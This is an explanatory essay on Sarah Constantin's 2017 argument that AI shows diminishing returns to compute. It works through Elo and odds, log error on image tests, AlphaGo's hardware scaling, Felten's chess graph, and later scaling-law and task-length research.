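# Sarah Constantin's 2017 argument for diminishing returns in AI performance

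## What did Constantin claim in 2017?

On 28 January 2017, Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and science writer, published *Performance Trends in AI* on her blog, Otium. She compiled published records of how well computers did in games, vision, speech and language, and asked how much the rise of deep learning had improved performance. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a web of simple calculating units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs fit the data. Constantin earned a doctorate in applied harmonic analysis from Yale in 2015 and has worked in machine learning at Palantir, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Starsky Robotics. Later in 2017, in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) merged her data into a larger public collection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation,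 a digital-rights group.

Her figures bear on whether AI gives diminishing returns, with each further gain requiring more hardware and data than the last. Some people expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improving AI leads to rapid, accelerating growth in AI ability. If returns diminish steeply enough, that process might stall. Others draw this inference from similar data, but Constantin's post doesn't discuss intelligence explosions.

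### Compute, Elo and returns

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Ten graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) provide as much compute in one day as one GPU does in ten.

An Elo rating measures playing strength, and only differences between ratings are meaningful. In the formula Constantin gives, a player with rating E has Q = 10^(E/400), and the ratio of two players' expected scores equals the ratio of their Qs. A player rated 2400 therefore has odds of ten to one against a player rated 2000, and a player rated 2800 has odds of a hundred to one against the same opponent. A 200-point lead gives odds of about three to one, which matches the 75% expected score in *Truth from Zero* (2017), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog.

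Returns are sublinear when doubling the input less than doubles the output, as when twice the machines raise a score from 100 to 150. Logarithmic returns are a more extreme case, in which each doubling of the input adds the same amount to the output. If one machine scores 10, two score 11, and four score 12, reaching 20 takes ten doublings, or about a thousand machines.

### Chess, Go and Atari

Constantin plotted the ratings of the best chess programs over time, partly from the records of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The line is roughly straight apart from a jump in 2008, which she attributed to better hardware. The program at the jump, Rybka 2.3.1, searched through trees of possible moves and replies and used no deep learning. Deep learning had barely reached chess by 2017. Giraffe, a deep learning program that Matthew Lai created at Imperial College London in 2015, had a rating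 of 2412. That is strong by human standards, since human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). But it was only about equal to the chess programs of the late 1990s, so deep learning was still well behind the older method. Constantin nevertheless thought that learning good moves from data was more impressive than brute calculation, and that programs like Giraffe might well improve with tuning.

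Go looked different at first, because Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil and was far stronger than earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, Pachi and Fuego. Those programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many continuations of a game to estimate which move is best. AlphaGo combined that search with neural networks, and it also ran on much more hardware and learned from much more data. Constantin adopted the argument of Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, that the extra hardware and data made the result less surprising.

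Brundage had set this out a year earlier in a post, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, and Brundage plotted the program's Elo rating against the number of GPUs. The ratings ranged from around 2200 for the weakest version to well over 3000 for the largest, which used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs. Hardware alone thus raised the same program from amateur to professional strength. Brundage estimated that with a single GPU, AlphaGo would have rated only slightly above the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen. But he also noted that even with its tree search switched off, AlphaGo outplayed every existing program that used tree search, which is hard to attribute to processors alone.

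Constantin concluded from this graph that exponential growth in hardware "produces only roughly linear (or even sublinear) growth" in Elo, which means logarithmic returns or worse. She also concluded that faster growth would take new algorithms as well as more hardware. Yet at the top of the same post she wrote that in games "you get out what you put in", meaning that exponential growth in data and compute yields exponential improvement in raw performance.

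The two statements are compatible because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. AlphaGo went from 2200 to 3000 Elo when DeepMind used 280 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs. That 800-point gain gives the large version odds of a hundred to one against the small one. The odds grew by roughly the same order as the hardware, while Elo rose by about 100 points with each doubling.

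Brundage thought the graph was promising. He extended the line from the two seconds per move in DeepMind's test to about five minutes per move, and found that more hardware or thinking time might by itself bring AlphaGo close to the champion Lee Sedol, whose rating he put near 3500. He assumed that returns to hardware would stay about the same at higher levels of skill, but said that they might not. He concluded that human level is not a natural stopping point for such methods.

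Constantin next looked at Atari video games. Researchers scored a program on each game by subtracting the points earned by random play from both the program's points and a human tester's, then dividing the program's result by the tester's. If random play earns 100 points, the tester 1,100 and the program 2,100, the program's score is 200%. Brundage's chart of these scores over time looked exponential to Constantin, and she remarked that the trend could still be linear in Elo. This is more an analogy than a conversion, because an Atari score is based on points in a fixed game, while Elo is based on wins against opponents. She had no results from before deep learning, so she could not say whether it had beaten an earlier trend. The programs were based on Q-learning, a method from 1989 in which a program learns to estimate how good each move is. The new element was the neural network that made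 the estimates.

She also watched the programs play. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, the program learned to tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. If it had also learned the law of reflection, it would have moved the bat to where the ball was going to land and waited there, but the bat jerked around instead. Constantin called this creative learning without conceptual learning, and a month later she built a whole argument on that distinction.

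### Images and speech

ImageNet is a collection of photographs used from 2010 in an annual image-labelling contest. Constantin saw a dramatic improvement in accuracy from 2012, when AlexNet, an entry from Geoffrey Hinton's group, won, followed by a levelling-off. She suggested that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. It puts the improvement at three years' worth of progress at the previous rate if measured by raw errors, four on a logarithmic scale and six by the reciprocal of the error rate. These figures are rough because only two earlier contests define the previous rate, but they support her judgement that deep learning broke the trend in vision. They don't cover the levelling-off, and she later withdrew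 the claim that progress was slowing.

Constantin's ImageNet evidence covered hardware as well as time. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had trained the same kind of network on different numbers of GPUs. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve over the hours of training, and the network moved along that curve faster with more GPUs. But each doubling of GPUs gave, in Constantin's words, "only a linear boost in speed". She inferred that in a contest with a fixed time limit, doubling the GPUs would bring a sublinear gain in accuracy.

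Her other vision test was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best programs of 1998 misread 0.7% to 0.8% of them. The error rate fell to 0.4% within five years, 0.39% within ten, 0.23% within fifteen and 0.21% within twenty. She wrote that errors took five years to halve and then twenty to halve again, though by her own dates the second near-halving took about fifteen. She credited deep networks with a huge improvement, but the best programs of 1998 already included convolutional networks, the same type of image-reading network that held the later records. She thought that performance was levelling off and that both image tests might be nearing the limit of what deep learning could do, which could easily be human level.

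Constantin found the other clear break in speech recognition. Error rates on conversational speech had stalled well above 10% until 2011, when researchers combined deep networks with the older statistical models and accuracy jumped. It kept improving after that. Figures from Nuance, which sells dictation software, rose steadily and perhaps exponentially, and Baidu improved even faster on Mandarin. By 2016 Microsoft held the record on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, with 6.3% of words wrong. Constantin judged that machines were still far from human accuracy and that, this far below the ceiling, they were improving linearly.

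### Translation and other language tasks

The translation figures are the least clear in the post. Researchers score machine translation with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with a reference version, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the OpenMT contest, the top Arabic-to-English score fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.4 in 2012, while the top Chinese-to-English score rose from 0.30 to 0.32. Google's new neural system of 2016 scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German, but the Latvian firm Tilde had already reported scores between 0.25 and 0.45 in 2012. Constantin found no improvement in these scores. Human judges, however, rated Google's neural translations 60% to 87% better than the old ones. She acknowledged that BLEU might not measure quality well and listed translation as ambiguous. That seems right, especially since the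 scores come from different languages and contests.

In three other language tasks she had a longer history to plot:

- On the analogy questions of the SAT, the American college entrance test, accuracy had risen in a roughly straight line until programs did about as well as the average applicant, and none of those programs used deep learning.
- Question answering had improved steadily, with a jump around 2006. Neural networks entered in 2014 and did not leap ahead of the best models of 2013.
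- In recognising paraphrases, accuracy had climbed for a decade, and the top result belonged to matrix factorisation, an older technique of linear algebra.

Deep learning, then, had not sped up progress in language. Constantin also suspected that returns to compute in language were sublinear, since hardware performance had been growing exponentially while scores rose only linearly. She said she was not very confident of this. She had no hardware figures for the language programs, and the inference holds only if their developers adopted faster hardware as it became available.

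### What she concluded from the trends

Constantin wrote that deep learning had produced sudden jumps in performance in vision and speech but not in strategy games or language, and that the results in translation and Atari were unclear. She speculated that deep learning suits sensory data, such as images and sounds, rather than symbols, perhaps because its networks resemble the brain's sensory cortex. In games, she thought its merit was that it let programmers turn Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, into better play.

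Returns to compute differed by field in the same way. In vision, returns were sublinear and flattened as programs reached and passed human accuracy, though she said this might only mean that the problem was nearly solved. In games, returns were proportional to compute, at least when performance is measured as the odds of winning. She concluded from this contrast that far-superhuman ability was more likely in game-like problems than elsewhere.

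Constantin had found no empirical evidence that the deep learning algorithms of the day were "headed for general AI in the near future". The jumps in vision and speech were the most suggestive evidence she had, but she could not tell whether they exceeded what the extra compute would have produced anyway. She also found no measurements of how well a program's skill carried over from one field to another. She quoted Brundage's view that researchers had so far found general methods for building narrow systems, and that success at this need not bring general systems much closer. She thought that whether deep learning could ever become general was perhaps a question for theory.

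### "Strong AI Isn't Here Yet"

She took up the theory on 21 February, in a post called *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*. She now argued that AI lacked a necessary ingredient of human-level thought, and that more of the same would be unlikely to supply it. This argument does not depend on the trend lines, and it differs from the claim of diminishing returns, which would mean that further progress takes more resources. She thought that if strong AI (human-level or higher cognition) arrived within a hundred years or so, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough, not just from bigger and slightly modified versions of existing systems.

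Constantin counted neural networks, which she dated to 1957, and backpropagation as major breakthroughs. Backpropagation calculates how to change each connection in a network to reduce its errors. She first dated it to 1986, then corrected the date to 1974. She counted three new network designs as minor breakthroughs: LSTMs (1997), which can hold information over long sequences; convolutional networks (1998); and neural Turing machines (2016), which add a memory that the network can read and write. She thought strong AI was very unlikely to come without at least minor advances.

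The missing ingredient concerns general statements such as "all men are mortal". Propositional logic joins statements with "and", "or" and "not", which is enough to say that Socrates is mortal and that Plato is mortal. A statement about all men requires predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". A program that learns from data works by induction, so after 999 mortal men it predicts that the thousandth will be mortal too. Deduction starts from the general rule and concludes that Socrates is mortal. Researchers knew how to assign probabilities to propositional statements, but Constantin wrote that they did not know how to do so coherently for general statements in predicate logic.

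The obstacle is defining "man". Suppose that a program's raw data are pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and some region of the space of all such pictures must count as "men". If a new camera produces pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, the old region no longer exists. Nothing guarantees that a new region will pick out the same things, or that what the program had learned about all men still applies. Constantin called a cluster of similar data points, such as pictures that resemble a certain stick figure, a percept. A concept, such as "man", keeps its identity when the raw data change. She did not think anyone knew how to build concepts into a learning machine.

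She then applied this to neural networks, which can be treated as simplified probabilistic models, with single numbers on their connections where a full Bayesian model would have probability distributions. She reasoned that if nobody knows how to handle predicate statements in the richer model, nobody knows how to do it in the simpler one either. But she acknowledged that the restricted setting might be easier, because some calculations that are not guaranteed to work in general probabilistic networks do work in networks without loops. She said she would have to learn more about this.

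Constantin also considered whether a trained network might form concepts on its own that researchers did not know how to write down. A robot that learns to cross a room, for example, might come to represent chairs and tables, and even learn that objects fall when dropped. She was sceptical. She argued that networks succeed at vision partly because their designers already understood a good deal about images, such as that natural pictures are mostly smooth, and built that knowledge in. She also pointed to biology, where bigger drug-screening programmes and more molecular data had not reliably produced more successful drugs.

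These are reasons for doubt, but they are far from a proof. Her argument depends on the claim that people must understand an ability before a machine can acquire it through training, which she supported with only one favourable example from vision and an analogy from another science. She also named no test that would show a network had learned a concept, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against her.

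Constantin closed by saying that her claim was only "that I don't think we're done." She did not argue that strong AI was impossible in principle, or that it would fail to arrive even with conceptual breakthroughs. She noted that researchers were already working on new approaches, such as programs that learn to write programs, that might lead to machines with concepts. She accepted that narrow AI might matter a great deal to the economy and culture. She also admired the people who worked on deep learning and was trying to catch up with the field herself.

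## Do her figures show diminishing returns?

The answer depends on the unit of performance. A chess program that gains 50 rating points a year improves at a steady rate in Elo but at an exponential rate in odds of winning. An image program whose accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5% gains only 2.5 percentage points but halves its errors. On most scales, Constantin's figures show that each extra machine improved performance less than the one before. They are much weaker evidence that each doubling added less than the last, and many of them track performance over time rather than with added compute.

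### Odds and Elo

In the Elo formula, a lead of D points gives odds of 10^(D/400), so the odds double with every 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120, points. If each doubling of compute adds g points, multiplying compute by C multiplies the odds by C^(g/120). This is a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The odds grow in proportion to compute when g is 120 and more slowly when g is lower.

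A hypothetical program that gains 50 Elo points each time its compute doubles would gain 500 points from ten doublings, giving it odds of about 18 to one against its old self. If its owners doubled the compute every year, compute would grow by 100% a year and the odds by about 33%. Both would grow exponentially, but after ten years the program would be using 1,024 times the compute for only about 18 times the odds.

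Constantin's summary for games conflated two claims. The first, that exponential growth in compute yields exponential growth in odds, holds for any program that gains a constant number of points per doubling of compute, however few. The second, that returns in games were linear, holds only if the program gains about 120 points per doubling.

DeepMind's own figures for AlphaGo can be used to check this. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, David Silver (2016) and his colleagues rated the program on different hardware at two seconds per move. The last column below shows the gain per doubling of GPUs, calculated from one row to the next.

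| GPUs | CPUs | Elo | Points per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 42 |

Going from one GPU to 280, or about 8.1 doublings, AlphaGo gained 987 Elo points, an average of 121 per doubling. That multiplied its odds of winning by about 290, almost exactly what linear returns require. But more than half of the gain came from adding the second GPU. A single GPU may have been a bottleneck, because AlphaGo's two networks, one proposing moves and one judging positions, normally ran on separate GPUs. From eight GPUs to 280, AlphaGo gained only 54 points per doubling, so 35 times the GPUs multiplied the odds by about five. In direct play, the 280-GPU version won 81% of its games against the eight-GPU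 version (95% confidence interval 65% to 91%).

The steps are uneven partly because DeepMind changed the set-up between versions. The 64-GPU version ran 12 searches in parallel, while the eight-GPU version ran 40, and the larger version won only 52% of the games between them. These figures also cover only the compute AlphaGo used while playing. Its networks had already finished training, so the test doesn't show how much more training would have improved its play.

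Older data point to sublinear returns too. Katja Grace's 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that doubling the number of machines adds 30 to 60 Elo points in chess. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Each level took roughly six times the speed, which is 77 points per doubling, and the gains shrank above 2000. Go programs gained around 100 points per doubling, again with smaller gains as compute grew. Returns are worse than logarithmic, even in Elo, where the gain per doubling shrinks.

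### The dispute over Felten's chess graph

A year after Constantin's post, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten ran into the same problem with units. On 4 January 2018, he published a graph of computer chess ratings, based on Eckersley and Nasser's data collection, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over thirty years, while computing capacity and algorithm performance had grown exponentially. Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill and concluded that exponential inputs had produced only linear output. He then used this conclusion in an argument about self-improving machines.

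Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, where he defined ExpElo as the exponential of the Elo rating. The two scales predict the same results, but a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in ExpElo. Anyone can rescale any steadily improving measure this way, so he asked which scale was more natural. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

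One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that people have only a ranking of players, and that any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but thought the error rate was a clear natural measure for image recognition. Another reader, commenting on Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten*, argued that most competitive ratings are non-linear by at least one important measure, the number of people at each level.

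Felten's appeal to custom is weak, because officials chose the customary scale to sort human players. Odds are more plausibly a real quantity, because doubling a player's strength on the odds scale doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, as the 2026 post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains. But the post also gives a reason not to equate odds with skill. The best chess programs never lose to a human, largely because they never make a clear mistake, yet people might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess.

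Measuring performance by the odds of winning does not make the returns linear. Felten estimated that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year and that computing power had doubled every 18 months. If the hardware used for chess kept pace, programs gained about 75 points per doubling. Over thirty years, computing power would have grown a millionfold and the odds 5,600-fold, with better algorithms supplying part of that gain. Felten's critics were right that the odds had grown exponentially, but returns had still diminished, as he said.

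He added that both scales would soon flatten, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes 50 moves a game and errs on 1% of them. About half of its games will be free of errors, and in those it will do as well as a perfect opponent. It will therefore score at least 25% overall, so its rating will be no more than about 200 points below perfect play. Using research by Ken Regan and others, Felten put perfect play at around 3600, the leading program Stockfish at around 3400 and DeepMind's new AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. A plateau near 3600 would reflect a limit of chess and would not be evidence that AI in general had little room left to improve.

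### Accuracy and log error

Accuracy has a ceiling too, at 100%. One reader discussing Constantin's post on the forum LessWrong objected that a program ten times better than another might score only one percentage point higher, because only one point was left to gain.

Suppose a program's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. The second gain is half the first, so progress seems to slow. But the error rate halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, so log error, the negative logarithm of the error rate, rises by the same amount at each step. On that scale, progress is steady.

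The same thing happened on ImageNet. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015), the Baidu paper behind Constantin's graph of GPUs and accuracy, lists the best error rates as 16.42% in 2012, 11.74% in 2013, 6.66% in 2014 and, from Google early in 2015, 4.82%. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points, then 5.1, then only 1.8. But measured in halvings of the error rate, the gains were 0.48, 0.82 and 0.47, so the last was about as large as the first.

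Constantin accepted the point and added a correction at the top of her January post, saying she had been wrong that progress in image recognition was slowing down. In log error, ImageNet results had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. On 20 February, the day before she published her argument about strong AI, she plotted log error for six image tests in *more on progress in image recognition* (Constantin, 2017). All except possibly MNIST showed a rising trend, and some were clearly linear.

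MNIST is rightly the exception. By her figures, the error rate fell by about 0.9 of a halving in the first five years and by about the same amount in the next fifteen or so, which means progress slowed to roughly a third of its earlier rate even in log error. Progress was also uneven. The error rate barely changed between the fifth and tenth years, fell by two-fifths over the next five, and then barely changed again. The test has 10,000 images, so the last improvement, from 0.23% to 0.21%, amounts to two images. With so few errors left, it is hard to tell from MNIST results whether a program is better or its score is due to chance.

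The correction also removed the contrast between vision and games on which Constantin had based her guess about far-superhuman ability. By February she found the two trends quite similar, with roughly straight lines in Elo for games and in log error for vision.

She now described marginal returns to GPUs and training data as "more or less constant, not falling". Returns can be constant for each doubling while still falling for each added GPU. If every doubling of compute cuts errors by a fifth, errors halve after about three doublings, so a developer who starts with 10 GPUs needs about 86 to halve them and about 740 to halve them again. Performance measured by log error then improves with the logarithm of compute. Constantin recognised part of this when she wrote that the curve would not bend upward, because deep learning algorithms "don't get smarter per GPU" as developers add more.

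Log error also doesn't suit every purpose. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the last fraction of a percent may be what makes an autopilot usable, whereas a program that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at almost any success rate. Log error counts a rise in success from 98% to 99% as a halving of the error, and a rise from 0% to 1% as almost nothing. That weighting is reasonable for the autopilot but absurd for the scientific program. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues more generally that slopes and speed-ups on such graphs mean little unless the scores have natural units.

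### Worn-out tests and poor ones

When programs make almost no errors on a test, their scores flatten near the maximum, which is called saturation. Using log error does not make a saturated test informative again. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* treats each test as an S-curve. Programs far below a test's difficulty score near chance, those close to it score steadily higher as they improve, and those far above it score near the maximum regardless of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests to place programs on a common scale, so that harder tests can measure progress after easier ones saturate. The size of a unit on this scale still depends on the curve shape that researchers assume. Constantin had only separate tests, each with its own maximum score.

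Her translation scores had a different fault, which was that they relied on BLEU. The LessWrong reader shared her doubts about that metric and pointed to human ratings in which neural translation came closer to human quality than the older method in every language compared. Eckersley and Nasser explain that researchers use BLEU because human judgement, though the final test of a translation's accuracy, is expensive and hard to replicate. The reader also noted that translation is a language task. If the human ratings are right, deep learning had improved at least one such task, contrary to Constantin's view that it had not sped up progress in language.

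Her reply on the forum was about the wider question. She agreed with another comment that better hardware raises the returns to work on software and research. She believed that deep learning by itself was probably not general intelligence, but she was unsure whether anyone was making progress towards it and thought it unsafe to assume that nobody was.

### Trends over time and returns to compute

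A graph of performance against time doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute, even when performance is measured in a suitable unit. Between 2010 and 2016, hardware became faster, datasets grew, researchers improved their algorithms and companies spent more. Constantin inferred roughly linear returns from a straight line in log error and the continuation of Moore's law. If developers also bought more chips, compute grew faster than Moore's law, and each doubling of compute improved performance less than she supposed. If better algorithms produced some of the gain, compute contributed even less.

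Better software explains part of the 2008 jump in chess ratings, which she attributed to hardware. Grace found that the Swedish rating list moved to new machines just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1. The machines had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. But two other lists that had kept their old hardware also recorded a large jump. Over a longer period, *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that better chess algorithms produced a gain equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute. Stockfish can match Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on a desktop processor from 1994.

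Researchers have to vary compute and hold everything else fixed to isolate its returns, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo's playing hardware. The Baidu graph mainly measures training speed, though it looks like the same experiment for vision. Wu and colleagues found that a network reached 80% accuracy 24.7 times faster on 32 GPUs than on one, or about 1.9 times faster per doubling. Perfect sharing of the work would double the speed each time, so the speed-up that Constantin had called only linear is nearly the best that extra processors can give.

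Her inference about a contest with a fixed time limit holds while the network is still learning. But given enough time, a network on one GPU can reach about the same accuracy as the same network on 32, so the graph has little bearing on how much accuracy a developer could gain by using the compute for a larger network or more data. Wu and colleagues did use extra compute in similar ways, training one model on small images and another on larger ones. The models had error rates of 7.96% and 7.42%, and averaging the two models' predictions lowered the rate to 6.97%. But they did not measure how accuracy changed as total training compute rose step by step. Systematic experiments of that kind came after Constantin's posts.

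## Have the trends held, and has Constantin changed her mind?

Later measurements mostly match the pattern Constantin saw when she plotted log error in February 2017, with each doubling of compute lowering log error by a roughly equal amount. She was less accurate about how far these improvements would take AI. By mid-2024 she had withdrawn her main doubt about AI, which was whether machine learning was progressing toward human-like intelligence at all.

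### Games, weather and oil

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) ran the kind of experiment that Constantin had lacked. Jones used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play, to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones varied network size, training length and board size, from 3×3 to 9×9, and found the highest Elo rating that could be reached with each amount of training compute.

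With very little compute, the programs played no better than at random. Once they began to improve, they gained about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until they played perfectly. That is about 150 points per doubling of compute, slightly more than the 120 needed to double the odds of winning. In this game, at least, Constantin was right that performance grows roughly in proportion to the resources put in.

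Jones's rule of thumb is that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same win rate occurs in a much simpler game, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Good play in Hex might therefore amount to searching a pool of strategies whose size depends on compute, though Jones allowed that the match could be a coincidence. Each step up in board size still multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also found that ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the compute used during play. DeepMind's hardware test of AlphaGo could not have measured this trade-off.

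In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found the same logarithmic rise in Elo when they trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago.

Returns look lower over the history of real programs. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, and in Go the gain was 246. Both are a little under 75 points per doubling, which is also what Felten's estimates imply for chess. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of winning by only about four.

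Even this probably overstates what compute contributed, because newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines. Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal, citing experiments within each field. Weather forecasters, for example, test whether a longer calculation improves the forecast before they ask for a bigger computer. Such experiments show that compute helps, but the estimate of how much still comes from the historical comparison.

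They looked at three practical fields as well:

- In weather forecasting, each tenfold increase in compute cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.
- In predicting the shapes of proteins, a tenfold increase went with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. Only five programs had usable compute figures.
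- At the oil company BP, it went with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of exploratory offshore wells, after an adjustment for the easy sites running out. Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four companies but had good enough data for only one.

They concluded that linear improvement takes exponential growth in compute, unlike the power laws that economists usually assume. For chess and Go, this contrast depends on measuring performance in Elo, since the same results form a power law when expressed as odds of winning. The weather results are harder to explain by the choice of unit, because degrees of temperature error are a natural measure.

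### Language models

Constantin suspected in 2017 that returns to compute in language were sublinear, but she had no hardware figures to test this. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published such figures in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next piece of text. A lower loss means better prediction. Loss fell as a power law in model size, amount of text and compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 for compute.

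That slope is very shallow. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute, and halving it again takes another million times as much.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, using the same training compute. Their formula for prediction error is also a power law, but it includes a minimum error above zero because no model can predict text perfectly.

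Constantin's suspicion was therefore correct if loss is the measure of performance. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall only slightly even when a model gets much better at a particular task.

### Flattening scores and lengthening tasks

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, tried to translate loss into a measure closer to ability by using MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Shukla drew an S-curve of accuracy against training compute and concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two percentage points. The curve reaches 90% accuracy at about 10^25 calculations and levels off at 95% with 5.6 times as many.

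Any fixed test flattens near its maximum, so this alone is weak evidence about ability. On Shukla's curve, going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute but halves the errors, which is a good return in log error. The levelling-off at 95% would be more troubling, but Shukla anchored the curve to just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points cannot fix both the slope and the ceiling of an S-curve. Shukla also took the exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues and applied it to compute, but in their formula it applies to the number of parameters.

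The largest training runs provide better evidence of a slowdown. *AI in 2025*, an essay that accompanied an annual review of AI safety research, estimates that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as Meta had used for Llama 3 405B. But smaller models with better post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text, outperformed both. The essay attributes this mainly to the cost of running very large models. Developers could get far more for their money from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

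The essay also reports that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had risen linearly while the length of software tasks that models could complete had grown exponentially. Both findings can describe the same progress, just as a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) explains why task length can grow so fast. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability p^n, so it has a 50% chance of finishing when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). At 99% reliability per step, that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. The gain of 0.9 percentage points looks trivial on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

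When errors are rare, this length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. Log error therefore has a practical meaning that it lacked in Constantin's image tests, because when it falls in a straight line, the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially. Returns to compute may still diminish. For example, if each doubling of compute cuts errors by a fifth, task length grows by only a quarter each time.

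Real models don't fit the assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. The models also made more mistakes in later turns when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. GPT-5, reasoning this way, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

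METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete in more realistic work. Its 50% time horizon is the time a human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicted that it would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute.

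*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows both how fast horizons are growing and how uncertain the estimates are. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all of the test's harder tasks.

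Statisticians have since checked how reliable the trend is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Models therefore crossed that range easily, and the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours was a much bigger achievement than the one from three minutes to 30.

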